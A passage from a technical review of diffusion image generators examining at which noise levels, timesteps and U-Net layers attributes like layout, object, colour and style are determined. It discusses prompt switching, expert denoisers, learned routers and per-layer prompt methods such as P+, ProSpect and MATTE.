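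The researchers chose starting values for these weights based on an assumption about when attributes form, so the learned weights are not a direct measurement of that timing. For people, λ_t started at 0 for timesteps from 0.8T upwards and at 1 below that. For scenes, the change came at 0.9T, and λ_t started at 1.2 below it. Weights for "smile" learned from three different photographs had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 means that the weights have the same pattern. For "tanned", the similarities ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. The shared starting values probably account for some of that agreement.

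The blend worked best for changes that cover most of the picture:

- **Style:** children's drawing, anime, cyberpunk, renaissance painting and Egyptian mural
- **Material, weather and time of day:** wood, red brick, snow, sunset and night
- **Some local changes:** facial expressions, cherry blossom and a rainbow

The method failed for hats, earrings, hair colour and cake toppings, and it couldn't remove people from a street. Adding a small accessory also tended to change the person's identity. Late formation alone doesn't seem to explain these failures, because an earring should then have been easy to add once the face was in place. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model has weaker control over fine detail. They also note that small edits are harder when the attribute is correlated with other parts of the image, which would explain why adding a hat also changes the face.

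### Restarting from a noised image

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced a related method that turns rough drawings into realistic pictures without a first prompt. The user supplies a guide, such as a few coarse strokes of colour. The method adds noise to the guide up to an intermediate time t₀, where 0 means no noise and 1 means pure noise, and then denoises from there. The noise hides the crude edges of the strokes but leaves their broad arrangement, and the model fills in the rest.

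A larger t₀ adds more noise, which makes the results look more realistic but resemble the guide less. Meng and colleagues found that values of 0.3 to 0.6 work well for reasonable guides. A blank white canvas needs more noise, because no realistic picture lies near it. They also proved that, if the denoiser's corrections are bounded in size, the squared distance between guide and result stays, with high probability, below a limit that grows with the variance of the added noise.

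A prompt switch continues from a state the model produced itself, including any faint traces of features that aren't yet visible. A restart instead adds fresh random noise to the finished image, which hides its weaker features. Restarting therefore combines the noise-recovery test with a new prompt.

Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, uses restarts in this way. *TRACE* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a noised version of the picture whose content is to be kept and takes the style from a reference image. It uses the text-to-image model Stable Cascade and a starting noise level of 0.7. The paper compares this with two alternatives on 13 content images and 15 style references.

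| Starting noise level | Style similarity | Similarity to the content image | Leakage from the style reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.6 | 74.8 | 14.6 |
| 0.7 | 34.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 |
| 1.0 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 43.8 |

Leakage measures how far the structure of the result moves from the content image towards the style reference. At 1.0 the run starts from a highly noisy state that preserves little of the original pose and layout. The style comes through strongly, but so do shapes and objects from the reference. At 0.5 the structure is already stable, and the new style comes through too weakly. The comparison covers only three values, so 0.7 is a rough compromise between these failures. Le and colleagues also report that references with strong shapes can still distort the content's outlines at 0.7.

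*FreePIH* (2023) uses far less noise for another kind of style transfer, blending an inserted object into a painting. It typically restarts from less than 0.2 of the total steps. Matching the object's surface to the surrounding paint probably requires changing only fine texture, whereas redrawing a whole photograph as a woodcut also changes its shapes and colours. The models and methods differ too, so we can't use the gap between 0.2 and 0.7 to determine exactly when style forms, but we would expect such a gap if "style" covers features at several scales.

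### A style that can change late may still form early

If switching the prompt late in generation has no effect, the model has stopped using the text by that point, at least for those prompts and that guidance strength. Balaji and colleagues demonstrated this for the last 7% of steps. The denoiser is still sharpening the image during those steps, and an editor can still change its texture by adding fresh noise.

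If switching the prompt late changes the style, this shows that style can still change at that point, but not that it normally forms then. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used "a photo of person" as the neutral prompt for people, and a photographic look is itself a style. The early steps may have already established that look before the new prompt changed it.

*InstaStyle* (2023), a method for generating images in the style of a reference picture, provides evidence that style can be present from the start of denoising. It runs the sampler backwards from the reference picture to find starting noise that would lead to it, a procedure known as inversion. The paper reports that this noise still has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.015 with respect to the picture, and that new images generated from it take on the picture's style. The method also describes the style in words, however,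 so the noise may not be the only source of the style. Inverted noise also differs from the random noise used in ordinary generation, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary starting noise carries style.

A more direct test would start with a prompt that names a style and delete the style words partway through. Yi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues removed whole captions instead, and found that doing so after the first 40% of steps hardly changed the images from Stable Diffusion. But they used MS-COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs and seldom ask for a style, so their experiments mostly measured when objects and scenes form.

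## Separate denoisers trained for separate noise levels

Balaji and colleagues proposed training several networks, called expert denoisers, each for its own range of noise levels. They argued that denoising at high noise is so different from denoising at low noise that a single network may not learn both well, and they switched prompts during generation to support the proposal. Their model, eDiff-I, runs only one expert at each sampling step, so the extra parameters don't make it slower.

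Expert denoisers like these improve image quality, and later papers cite eDiff-I for the view that structure forms at high noise and detail at low noise. But the experts could improve images for reasons mostly unrelated to when concepts form.

### How eDiff-I splits the noise levels

For each training example, Balaji and colleagues draw σ, the standard deviation of the noise, from a log-normal distribution in which ln σ has mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2. Half of the training examples therefore have σ below 0.30, and very noisy examples are rare.

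Balaji and colleagues first trained one network on all noise levels, then made two copies and trained one further on the less noisy half of the examples and the other on the noisier half. Each copy could be split again, giving a binary tree in which every network at a given level covers an equal share of the training examples. A complete tree would have 512 networks at the ninth level. They found that many of the networks for intermediate noise levels added little, so they mostly extended the tree at the least noisy and noisiest ends.

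The table covers the high-noise end, with thresholds calculated from the log-normal distribution. For example, the top 1/512 of a bell curve begins about 2.885 standard deviations above the mean, so ln σ = −1.2 + 1.2 × 2.885 ≈ 2.26 and σ ≈ 9.6.

| Share of training examples covered | σ above | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 500,000 |
| Noisiest 1/2 | 0.30 | 50,000 |
| Noisiest 1/4 | 0.68 | 130,000 |
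| Noisiest 1/8 | 1.2 | 40,000 |
| Noisiest 1/16 | 1.9 | 190,000 |
| Noisiest 1/32 | 2.8 | 100,000 |
| Noisiest 1/512 | 9.6 | 50,000 |

Each network starts from the weights of the one above it. The paper lists a low-noise network as the starting point for the noisiest 1/8, but this is probably a misprint.

The final system keeps three experts. The high-noise expert, written E⁹₅₁₁, covers the noisiest 1/512 of the distribution. The low-noise expert covers the least noisy 1/8, where σ is below about 0.076, although the training schedule in the appendix suggests 1/16. The third expert covers the noise levels in between.

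### How much the experts improved the images

The fairest test in the paper compared four experts, one for each quarter of the noise distribution, with a single network trained for 800,000 iterations. To make the experts, Balaji and colleagues trained a shared network for 500,000 iterations, split it in two and trained each half for 50,000, then split again and trained each quarter for another 50,000. Both designs used the same number of training examples, since 500,000 + 2 × 50,000 + 4 × 50,000 = 800,000. Each quarter of the noise distribution also received the same amount of training in both, equivalent to 200,000 iterations.

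The researchers generated images for 5,000 captions from each of two datasets, at guidance strengths from 0 to 10. The ensemble had the better trade-off between FID and CLIP score throughout. It also had four times as many denoiser parameters, so the test can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

eDiff-I then reports FID for larger systems on 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Its system first generates a 64 × 64 pixel image, which a second diffusion model, the upsampler, enlarges to 256 × 256. The parameter counts include the text encoders.

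| Configuration | Base model | Upsampler | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One shared network | One network | 6.8 billion | 7.35 |
| B | One shared network | Two experts | 7.1 billion | 7.26 |
| C | High-noise expert and one other | Two experts | 8.1 billion | 7.11 |
| D | Three experts | Two experts | 9.1 billion | 6.95 (7.04 in the text) |

The high-noise expert accounts for the improvement of 0.15 between B and C. Adding the low-noise expert brought a further improvement of 0.16 according to the table, or 0.07 according to the text. These differences are small, and the networks had different training histories. For example, the network that covers all the other noise levels in C continues from a base model that had already trained for 1.45 million iterations.

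Balaji and colleagues also show two prompts for which configuration C did better than A. For a prompt describing an origami monkey riding a bike on a mountain, A left out the mountain. For one describing teddy bears in jerseys with a word printed on them, A misspelled the word. The missing mountain could well be a failure at high noise. It's harder to see how a high-noise expert would correct spelling, because small letters in a 64 × 64 image are invisible at that stage. The upsampler also differs between A and C, so it may have helped with the letters.

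### What the high-noise expert covers

Very few training examples fall within the range of E⁹₅₁₁, but the sampler spends a good deal of time there. Balaji and colleagues used 25 sampling steps and don't state how they spaced them. Tsui, Gu and Liu (2026), in *Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training*, describe a sampler that reduces σ by a constant factor at each step, from 80 to 0.002. With that spacing, the share of steps above 9.6 is

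ln(80 / 9.6) / ln(80 / 0.002) ≈ 2.12 / 10.6 ≈ 20%

or about five steps out of 25. The same calculation for all three experts gives:

| Expert | σ | Share of training examples in the full distribution | Share of sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High noise | Above 9.6 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Middle | 0.076 to 9.6 | 87% | 46% |
| Low noise | Below 0.076 | 12.5% | 34% |

The share of sampling steps in this range depends on the sampler. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, σ = 9.6 corresponds to about t = 670, so a sampler with evenly spaced timesteps would take about a third of its steps in this range.

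The high-noise expert may have helped mainly because the shared network had too little training at noise levels that the sampler uses heavily. Balaji and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 images, of which only about four on average are noised above σ = 9.6 when the network covers all noise levels. In its last 50,000 iterations, the high-noise expert trained on about 100 million images in that range. A shared network would need more than 25 million iterations to train on as many. Drawing high-noise examples more often during ordinary training might have given some of the same benefit.

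This explanation applies to configurations C and D, which had the best FID scores. It can't account for the four-expert comparison, in which each quarter of the distribution received equal training in both designs.

The ranges also fit poorly with a division into layout, objects, style and detail. At σ = 9.6, the SNR (1/σ²) is about 0.011. By the averaging argument, an evenly coloured block of 8 × 8 pixels is still slightly weaker than the noise, while a block covering a quarter of the picture is much stronger. The high-noise expert therefore relies on very large areas and the prompt.

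Choi and colleagues' content stage covers SNRs from 0.01 to 1 in 256 × 256 pixel images. Shrinking such an image to 64 × 64 raises the SNR by a factor of 16, so the equivalent range for eDiff-I's base model is roughly σ = 2.5 to σ = 0.25. The middle expert handles this whole range. The low-noise expert takes over at an SNR of about 175, where hardly any visible change remains. Most of what a viewer would call the objects and their features therefore forms within a single network's range, and the gains from the other two experts don't show the order in which those features form.

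### Ten equal blocks of timesteps

*ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues at Baidu, 2022) divides 1,000 timesteps into ten equal blocks and gives each block its own U-Net with 2.2 billion parameters. The ten U-Nets share a text encoder with 1.3 billion parameters, for a total of about 24 billion.

The researchers first trained a single U-Net for 350,000 steps. They then copied it into ten experts, each responsible for different timesteps, and continued training for 90,000 steps. For each example they drew a random timestep and updated only the corresponding expert, so each expert received about a tenth of the additional training.

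Equal blocks of timesteps divide the noise levels very differently from equal shares of a log-normal distribution. If Feng and colleagues' linear schedule matches that of Ho and colleagues, the noise is stronger than the image throughout seven of the ten blocks, and the range of eDiff-I's high-noise expert would fill a little over three blocks. Because Feng and colleagues sampled timesteps uniformly, about a third of their training examples would have fallen in that range, compared with 0.2% for eDiff-I. Their model also improved with experts, so a shortage of high-noise training examples can't be the only reason that experts help.

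On MS-COCO, FID improved from 8.07 with one network to 7.23 with ten experts. But the ten-expert model had trained for longer, because Feng and colleagues measured the single network before the second stage began. They ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using U-Nets of 870 million parameters each. After a shared stage of 500 million training examples, they trained each expert on another 200 million, and a single network on as many additional examples as all the experts combined. One network with 400 million more examples did about as well as two experts with 200 million each, but with more training, the single network fell behind.

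The near-tie at two experts fits better with a limit on capacity than with high and low noise being incompatible tasks. If they were incompatible, separating them should have helped straight away. With a capacity limit, one network would perform about as well as two experts until it had learned about as much as its parameters can hold.

Feng and colleagues also report that, with ten experts, the numerals on clocks became clearer, a wolf and its suit had more natural proportions, and some pictures that had looked like cartoons became more photorealistic. Because all ten experts were added at once, we can't tell from these examples which noise levels caused which change.

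Feng and colleagues' attention maps cast some doubt on the idea that the model ignores the prompt late in generation. Attention to the text is spread almost evenly over the image near t = 1000 but is concentrated on the foreground objects near t = 1. They suggest that the model still uses the text to fill in details in these regions. Attention weights are weak evidence of influence, but words may still affect an object's details after the layout has settled.

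### Experts in video generators

Wan 2.2, a text-to-video model released in 2025, also uses one expert at high noise and another at low noise. *Phased DMD* (Fan, Qiu et al., 2025) gives Wan 2.2's size as 28 billion parameters, twice the 14 billion of Wan 2.1. The paper reports that the benefit of separate experts is especially clear in video, where the high-noise expert is good at capturing motion.

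Motion is a useful addition to the usual list of layout, objects, style and detail. A large movement changes where things are in many frames, so it is plausibly determined at high noise, together with the composition. But Fan and colleagues cite eDiff-I for the general division between structure and detail, so their description of that division isn't independent evidence for it.

Fan and colleagues study distillation, which trains a model to generate in a few steps what a slower model generates in many. Earlier distillation methods often produced less varied images and slower movement in video. Fan and colleagues train one expert at a time, starting at high noise. The first expert learns to produce images or videos that still contain a set amount of noise, and later experts continue from there. They report that this improves variety and motion, including for Qwen-Image, an image model with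 20 billion parameters.

To train this way, they had to solve a technical problem. While the first expert learns, the system has no clean images to compare with, only partly noised ones. For a network that predicts the clean image, Fan and colleagues replace the usual target x_0 with

x_s / α_s − (α_t · σ_s² / (α_s² · σ_t|s)) · ε

Here x_s is the partly noised image, α and σ are the weights of image and noise at levels s and t, σ_t|s is the amount of noise added between the two levels, and ε is that added noise. The first term rescales x_s, and the second corrects, on average, for the noise x_s still contains.

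The formula was tested on a toy problem in which the "image" was a single number with four possible values. A network trained only on the noisier half of the process followed nearly the same paths as one trained on the whole process. High-noise denoising can therefore be learned as a separate task, without any clean examples. This makes a high-noise expert practical, but it doesn't establish which visible features that expert controls.

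### More parameters or a narrower range

Tsui and colleagues directly tested why separate networks help. They start from the fact that the training loss at each noise level depends only on examples at that level. Networks with unlimited capacity would therefore reach the same best solution whether or not they shared parameters, so any advantage of sharing or splitting must come from the limits of real networks.

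One experiment trained small models on CIFAR-10 and compared a single network with four, dividing the noise levels among the four in two ways. In the first, each network handled a continuous range of levels, as in eDiff-I. In the second, each network handled every fourth level, so each one covered the full range from high to low noise.

| Networks | Width of each | Total parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
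| One | 32 | 3.5 million | 9.45 |
| Four, every fourth level | 32 | 14 million | 9.59 |
| Four, continuous ranges | 32 | 14 million | 7.11 |
| One | 64 | 14 million | 4.68 |

The first two rows suggest that added parameters alone don't explain why experts help. Four networks that each covered the full range of noise levels had four times the parameters of one network, but their FID was no better. The difference between 9.45 and 9.59 is within the variation Tsui and colleagues saw between training runs. FID fell to 7.11 when each network covered a narrower range.

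In the last row, a single wide network with 14 million parameters beat four specialised networks with the same total, which limits what we can conclude from that improvement. If high- and low-noise denoising interfered badly with each other, we would expect the specialised networks to do better. Instead, a shared network seems able to reuse many of its features across noise levels.

Larger models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave a similar result. Replacing one transformer with four of the same design improved FID from 66.4 to 50.0, but a single larger transformer with about as many parameters as the four combined reached 39.9. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of using four networks almost disappeared when the networks were wider. At width 64, four networks scored 4.65 and one scored 4.68.

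Expert denoisers are attractive in practice because two experts double the parameters without slowing each sampling step, while doubling the parameters of a single network usually does slow it. eDiff-I and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 compare experts with a single network that uses the same compute per step. This comparison is useful to a developer but is a poor test of whether two noise ranges involve different kinds of visual decision. The evidence from Tsui and colleagues is also limited, since their image models are small and take no text prompts or guidance.

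### Why neighbouring noise levels belong together

A network can use nearly the same calculation at two similar noise levels, because the ideal predictions of the clean image are close, but it needs different calculations at very different levels.

Tsui and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on a shared network's error. They place the noise levels in the order in which the network's timestep labels represent them. Let d_i be the difference between the ideal predictions at two neighbouring labels, and let ℓδ be the largest change the network can make between those labels. If e_k is the network's error at level k, then

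Σ e_k² ≥ ¼ · Σ (d_i − ℓδ)₊²

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the ideal predictions at the two noise levels differ by more than the network's prediction can change between them, the network has to be wrong at one or both levels.

The bound depends on which noise levels are neighbours, but not on whether the labels run from noisy to clean or the reverse. Tsui and colleagues confirmed this by relabelling the levels and retraining. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 0.4640 with the labels in order and 0.4633 with the order reversed. Shuffling them completely raised it to 0.4761, 2.6% higher than with the labels in order. The network learns a set of related denoising problems, and the progression from high noise to low noise comes from the sampler.

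The researchers used the same theory to choose where to divide the noise levels. They measured how much the ideal prediction changes between neighbouring levels, then gave each of four networks an equal share of the total change. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average loss from 0.4530 to 0.4414, with nearly all the improvement in the least noisy range. Boundaries calculated from an artificial dataset gave a loss of 0.4539, about the same as the original division, so good boundaries depend on the images. They mark where the denoising calculation changes quickly, which may or may not be where a viewer would notice a new object or style.

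### A router that separates high and low noise

In eDiff-I and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, the researchers decide which expert handles each noise level. In *DyLoMo-DiT*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), the network learns how to divide the work. Their diffusion transformer contains mixture-of-experts layers, in which each expert is a small part of one layer rather than a whole denoiser. A component called a router selects which experts process each image token. In the version they analysed, each layer has four groups of 16 experts, and the router selects six from each group.

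The router learned to use different experts at high and low noise. Almost all of the change happened between t = 560 and t = 550, and it happened in every layer. Li, Liu and colleagues compared timesteps ten apart using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of use are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The divergence was 0.287 between t = 560 and t = 550 and at most 0.0005 between any other neighbouring timesteps. For 47% of the experts, more than 80% of their use was on one side of the switch.

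This supports the view that high and low noise call for different calculations, because nobody assigned the experts to noise levels. But the other 53% of experts specialized less, so the network still shared much of its capacity across noise levels.

The router has no direct timestep input, but the timestep still affects it, because the rest of the network uses the timestep to rescale the activations that reach the router. The network's learned representation of the timestep also changes abruptly at the same point as the routing. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the signal-to-noise ratio there is about 0.045 and changes only slightly between t = 560 and t = 550. The picture can't go from rough layout to finished objects in such a short interval, so the sudden switch probably reflects how the network learned to handle a gradual change in its task.

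DyLoMo-DiT runs its middle layers three times when t is below 500 and only once at higher noise. This uneven schedule seems to strengthen the experts' specialisation without being its only cause. In a version that always ran the middle layers twice, 36% of experts were strongly one-sided, compared with 47% under the uneven schedule. But routing hardly changed at t = 500, where the schedule changes, and a version without repeated layers also switched abruptly. All these measurements come from a model that takes class labels, so they don't show whether the router would respond in the same way to the objects and styles in a text prompt.

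### Difficult denoising and the timing of concepts

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested at which noise levels extra computation helps most. With the same average amount of computation, running the middle layers more often at low noise improved FID by 3% to 5% in their main models. Running them more often at high noise made FID 33% worse in the smallest of these models. The error in the predicted noise fell most at around t = 150 to 200, where the SNR is about 2 to 4. Much of the recognisable content is already visible by then, but extra computation still helps, perhaps because the network has many fine patterns to restore at once.

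At very high noise, even an ideal denoiser predicts a blur, so additional computation may barely reduce the loss. But a slight shift in that blur towards a dark scene or a large shape on the left can still affect all later denoising steps. The capacity a noise level needs is therefore a poor measure of how much that level determines about the final image.

This distinction also helps explain why the boundaries in these systems differ. The high-noise expert of eDiff-I covers SNRs below about 0.011, the router in DyLoMo-DiT switches near 0.045, and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 has a boundary every 100 timesteps. The models use different image sizes and representations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. None of the researchers chose or found a boundary by checking when a particular object, colour or style settled.

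Expert denoisers pass only the noisy image to one another, so a researcher can replace one and leave the rest unchanged. Tsui and colleagues retrained one of 16 networks from scratch, and FID barely changed, from 7.81 to 7.79. They also combined a transformer with three U-Nets, trained on different machines, and FID was 5.43, compared with 4.65 for four matching U-Nets.

One could test style by training a high-noise expert on paintings and a low-noise expert on photographs of the same subjects. If the finished images had the palette of the paintings and the surface texture of the photographs, that would show that palette is set at high noise levels and surface texture at low ones. Training new experts for every concept would take a lot of compute. Using one network and giving it different prompts at different timesteps takes much less.

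## Giving each timestep and each layer its own prompt

The prompt enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net through 16 cross-attention layers, and normally every layer receives the same text at every sampling step. Researchers can instead vary the text by layer, by step, or both. If a word changes the image only when certain layers receive it at certain steps, the model probably determines the feature the word describes in those layers at those steps.

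### One vector per layer or one vector per stage

Most of this work comes from research on personalisation, in which a user supplies a few photographs of, say, a particular teapot and wants the model to draw it in new scenes. A standard method, textual inversion, adds a new word for the teapot. Without changing the diffusion model, it adjusts the word's vector, a list of 768 numbers, until the model denoises the photographs well with that word in the prompt. This single vector has to describe the teapot's shape, colour and pattern.

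In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) learned a separate vector for each of the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first used ordinary prompts to find out what the layers do. When they gave "red cube" to the low-resolution layers and "green lizard" to the high-resolution ones, the model generated a green cube. Swapping the prompts gave a red lizard.

They then tested 64 random pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting". One prompt went to a set of layers that started in the middle of the U-Net and grew outwards, and the other went to the remaining layers. They made eight images for each combination of prompt pair and layer set, and used CLIP to measure which prompt's object, colour and style each image matched. The object matched the prompt given to the coarse, low-resolution layers. The colour changed fully only when the outermost, high-resolution layers had switched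 too. Style fell in between, and every layer contributed to it.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *ProSpect*, instead split the 1000 timesteps into ten equal stages, learned one vector for each stage, and used it in every layer. With 50 sampling steps, each vector is active for five steps. They concluded that the model generates layout first, then content, then material and style, with colour appearing early alongside layout.

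Their examples complicate the last part of that order. They generated paintings in the style of two artists and deleted the artist's name from the prompt during part of the run. Deleting "Picasso" during the first half removed the style, but deleting it between 50% and 80% of the way through made little difference. The Monet painting kept its style when the name was deleted during the first half, but lost its brushstrokes when the name was deleted in the later period. These are single examples, but they are what we would expect if Picasso's style depends mainly on distorted shapes and Monet's on brushwork.

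*An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues, 2023) found that P+ and ProSpect both mix attributes that a user may want to separate. In one test, the reference image showed four red items arranged two by two, and the goal was to draw sunflowers in the same arrangement. P+ reproduced the arrangement but drew roses, and ProSpect drew red sunflowers.

Agarwal and colleagues at Adobe attribute the failures to which layers and timesteps each vector covers. A P+ vector stays the same at every timestep. If a coarse layer uses the text for layout at first and for the object later, its vector has to describe both, so a user who reuses it for the layout gets the object too. Colour and style share vectors in other layers in the same way. A ProSpect vector goes to every layer, so the vectors for the early stages carry layout, colour and style together.

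### Twelve prompts for one image

To separate these attributes, Agarwal and colleagues varied the prompt by layer and by time together. They divided the 16 layers into three groups:

- **Coarse:** four layers in the middle of the U-Net, which work on grids of 8 × 8 or 16 × 16
- **Moderate:** seven layers on either side of these, with grids of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32
- **Fine:** the five outermost layers, with grids of 64 × 64

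They also divided the run into four stages, which cover 20%, 20%, 40% and 20% of the timesteps. The first stage ends at t = 800, where the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.04. Three groups and four stages give 12 cells, and each cell can have its own prompt.

The table shows their main example. The model produced a standing red cat in the style of an oil painting, and the words that match this image are in bold.

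| Layers | Stage 1 (t = 1000 to 800) | Stage 2 (t = 800 to 600) | Stage 3 (t = 600 to 200) | Stage 4 (t = 200 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | green cow, **standing** | green **cat**, sitting | green **cat**, sitting | green cow, sitting |
| Moderate | **red** lizard, sitting, **oil painting** | **red** lizard, sitting, **oil painting** | white lizard, sitting, graffiti | white lizard, sitting, graffiti |
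| Fine | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti |

The image showed a standing cat, even though "standing" was in only one of the 12 cells and "cat" in two. "Sitting" was in 11 and "lizard" in eight.

Cats and cows both have four legs, so the outline of a cow from the first stage might have helped the model draw a cat later, but another grid makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. For that grid, the coarse layers received "cat, on a table" in the first stage and "ball, under a table" in the next two, and the result was a ball on a table. The object changed to one with a very different shape but kept the position set in the first stage.

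### The map and its gaps

From examples like these, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that each attribute depends on the text in only a few cells:

| Layers | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Layout | Object | Object | No effect |
| Moderate | Colour and style | Colour and style | No effect | No effect |
| Fine | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

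"Layout" here covers an animal's pose and an object's position relative to a table. Layout is the best-supported entry because, in several grids, the coarse layers received a prompt for one layout in the first stage and for a conflicting one afterwards, and the image showed the first layout.

The timing of the other attributes is less certain. In the cat example, the moderate layers were given "red" in both of the first two stages, so the example doesn't show whether both stages need it. In a simpler grid, "red" appeared in the first stage and the later prompts mentioned no colour, but the cat was still red. The examples also always give the object's name to the coarse layers in both the second and third stages, so they don't show whether both are necessary. The second stage may often be enough, since Stable Diffusion barely needed the text after the first 40% of steps in Yi and colleagues'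 tests.

Agarwal and colleagues write that naming a style in the coarse layers had no effect, but the coarse prompts in the cat example don't name a style. The grid therefore doesn't rule out that the coarse layers contribute to style, as they did in Voynov and colleagues' experiments.

The two groups also disagree about the fine layers, partly because they name them differently. Voynov and colleagues count the 32 × 32 layers as fine, and Agarwal and colleagues count them as moderate. But their results for the 64 × 64 layers differ too. Voynov and colleagues found that colour switched completely only when the prompt in those layers was also switched, whereas in Agarwal and colleagues' cat example, a blue prompt there had no effect. The P+ result is an average over 64 pairs of prompts, so "no effect" is probably too strong as a general claim.

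The claim that the last stage has no effect also applies only to the four attributes on the map. A prompt can still change material and fine texture late in the run. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues added "yarn" to a sphere's prompt in the last fifth of the run, the surface took on a woollen texture and became less reflective. Deleting a parrot's description from the prompt for the last 30% of the run blurred its plumage and dulled its beak.

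The map puts style earlier than the common summary does. The prompt had to mention an oil painting by t = 600. This agrees with the experiments of Wu and colleagues, who had to introduce a Renaissance style at t = 900 to get a good result. The map also puts some of the object's identity later than style, although the two overlap in the second stage.

### Turning the map into four learned words

Agarwal and colleagues used the map to build MATTE, a personalisation method that learns four new words from one reference image, one each for its colour, object, style and layout. Each word appears only in the prompts for its own cells of the map. During training, the method draws a random timestep and updates only the words that are active at that timestep. At t = 500, for example, it can update the object word through the coarse layers but leaves the other three words unchanged.

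This arrangement separates layout from object by time, and layout from colour by layer. It can't separate colour from style, because they have the same cells. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual denoising loss L_R, along with another for the object:

L = L_R + 0.1 · L_CS + 0.1 · L_O

L_CS = ‖c − s‖² − ‖c_gt − s‖²

L_O = ‖o − o_gt‖²

Here c and o are the text encoder's vectors for the learned colour and object words, and c_gt and o_gt are vectors for the correct colours and object. A program extracts the correct colours from the reference image, and the object's class name is already known. The vector s represents a style word, such as "graffiti", drawn at random from a list of about 30.

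The object penalty pulls the learned word towards the class name. The colour penalty is meant to make the learned colour word and the true colours equally distant from each style. But the second term of the printed formula doesn't depend on c, so minimising L_CS would just move c towards the style words. The intended formula probably uses the absolute value or the square of the difference. Even then, the penalty would only narrow the choice of c, because equal distances from 30 style words can't determine a vector of several hundred numbers.

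To compare MATTE with the older methods, Agarwal and colleagues took one attribute from a reference image and specified another in the prompt. Where possible, they then used CLIP to score how well the images matched both attributes, with higher scores being better.

| Attributes to separate | MATTE | P+ | ProSpect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and colour | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Layout and object | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
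| Layout and style | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Colour and object | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Colour and style | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Object and style | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The differences give the map some indirect support. P+ is furthest behind MATTE on the colour-style and layout-object pairs, the two pairs that share layers on the map. ProSpect is furthest behind on the layout-colour and colour-style pairs, which share early stages. MATTE being a better method overall would not obviously explain this pattern.

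But the comparison depends on the map, because Agarwal and colleagues also had to choose which of the older methods' vectors to use for each attribute. For colour, they kept 12 of the 16 P+ vectors and the first four of ProSpect's ten. A different choice might have changed the scores. Training with the correct colour and object labels also helped MATTE.

Those labels also make it easier to score well on another test, which compared images made with the learned words to images made with the correct labels. Adding the two penalties raised the similarity from 0.62 to 0.71 for colour and from 0.65 to 0.72 for objects, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 for style. Training used the correct labels for colour and objects, the two attributes that gained more. Layout had no score because layouts have no standard labels. In a survey of 24 people, MATTE's images received 74.6% of the choices, compared with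 13.2% for ProSpect and 12.2% for P+. This shows that the method works well for users, but it gives little evidence about individual cells.

### Do time and layer act independently?

Each attribute on the map fills a rectangle, made up of certain layers during certain stages. Let E(l, t) be the effect on one attribute of the text that layer group l receives in stage t. A rectangle means that

E(l, t) = A(l) · B(t)

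where A(l) is 1 for the layers that matter and 0 for the rest, and B(t) does the same for the stages. A function of this form is called separable. The important layers are the same whenever the text has any effect, so two simple experiments, one on layers and one on stages, would be enough to map a single attribute.

Separability can also hold when the effects are gradual. Suppose that in the first stage, the coarse layers influence a separable attribute three times as much as the moderate layers do. The ratio should still be three to one in the second stage, even if both effects are weaker by then.

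Which attributes the model takes from the text depends on the combination of stage and layer. The coarse layers use the text for layout in the first stage and for the object in the next two. In the first stage, the moderate layers use the text for colour and style. It would therefore be wrong to call the coarse layers "the layout layers" or the first stage "the layout stage".

The neat rectangles may partly reflect Agarwal and colleagues' choice of examples, which usually gave the same word to a block of neighbouring cells. If control over colour moved gradually from one group of layers to another during the run, such examples could easily fail to show it. They describe their analysis as exhaustive, but illustrate it with seven grids and don't give success rates over many random starts.

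A full factorial test would try every combination. With two colours, such as red and green, and 12 cells, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill the grid. Running each with 20 starting noises would produce about 82,000 images, which is feasible. Treating all 16 layers separately would give 64 cells and about 18 quintillion combinations, so researchers could test only a sample of them.

Random assignment would take less compute. In each run, every cell would get a colour, object, pose and style, each drawn independently at random. After several thousand runs, a statistical model could estimate how much each cell affects each attribute. The model should also include the 66 possible pairs of cells, because two cells may be able to replace each other. If "red" in either the first or the second stage is enough to make a cat red, changing one stage at a time will make both look unimportant. Zhang,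 Dong and colleagues had a related problem, since changing the text in just one of their ten stages often had little visible effect.

The test would also need a reliable way to score the layout and a varied set of words. Switching from a cat to a cow is much easier than switching from a cat to a ball, so a single pair of objects could give a misleading result.

### Layer rankings at every timestep

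*Conditional Balance* (Cohen, Nir and Shamir, 2024) partially tests whether style is separable. It examines the 70 self-attention layers of SDXL to find those most sensitive to style, so that a style reference can act on them without disturbing the rest of the image.

They generated five images of the same object in each of ten painters' styles and kept its shape roughly constant with an edge map. At each timestep, they summarised every layer's activations by their means and standard deviations, then measured how much these summaries differed between images. The score for layer l at timestep t is

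G(l, t) = D_in(l, t) / D_out(l, t)

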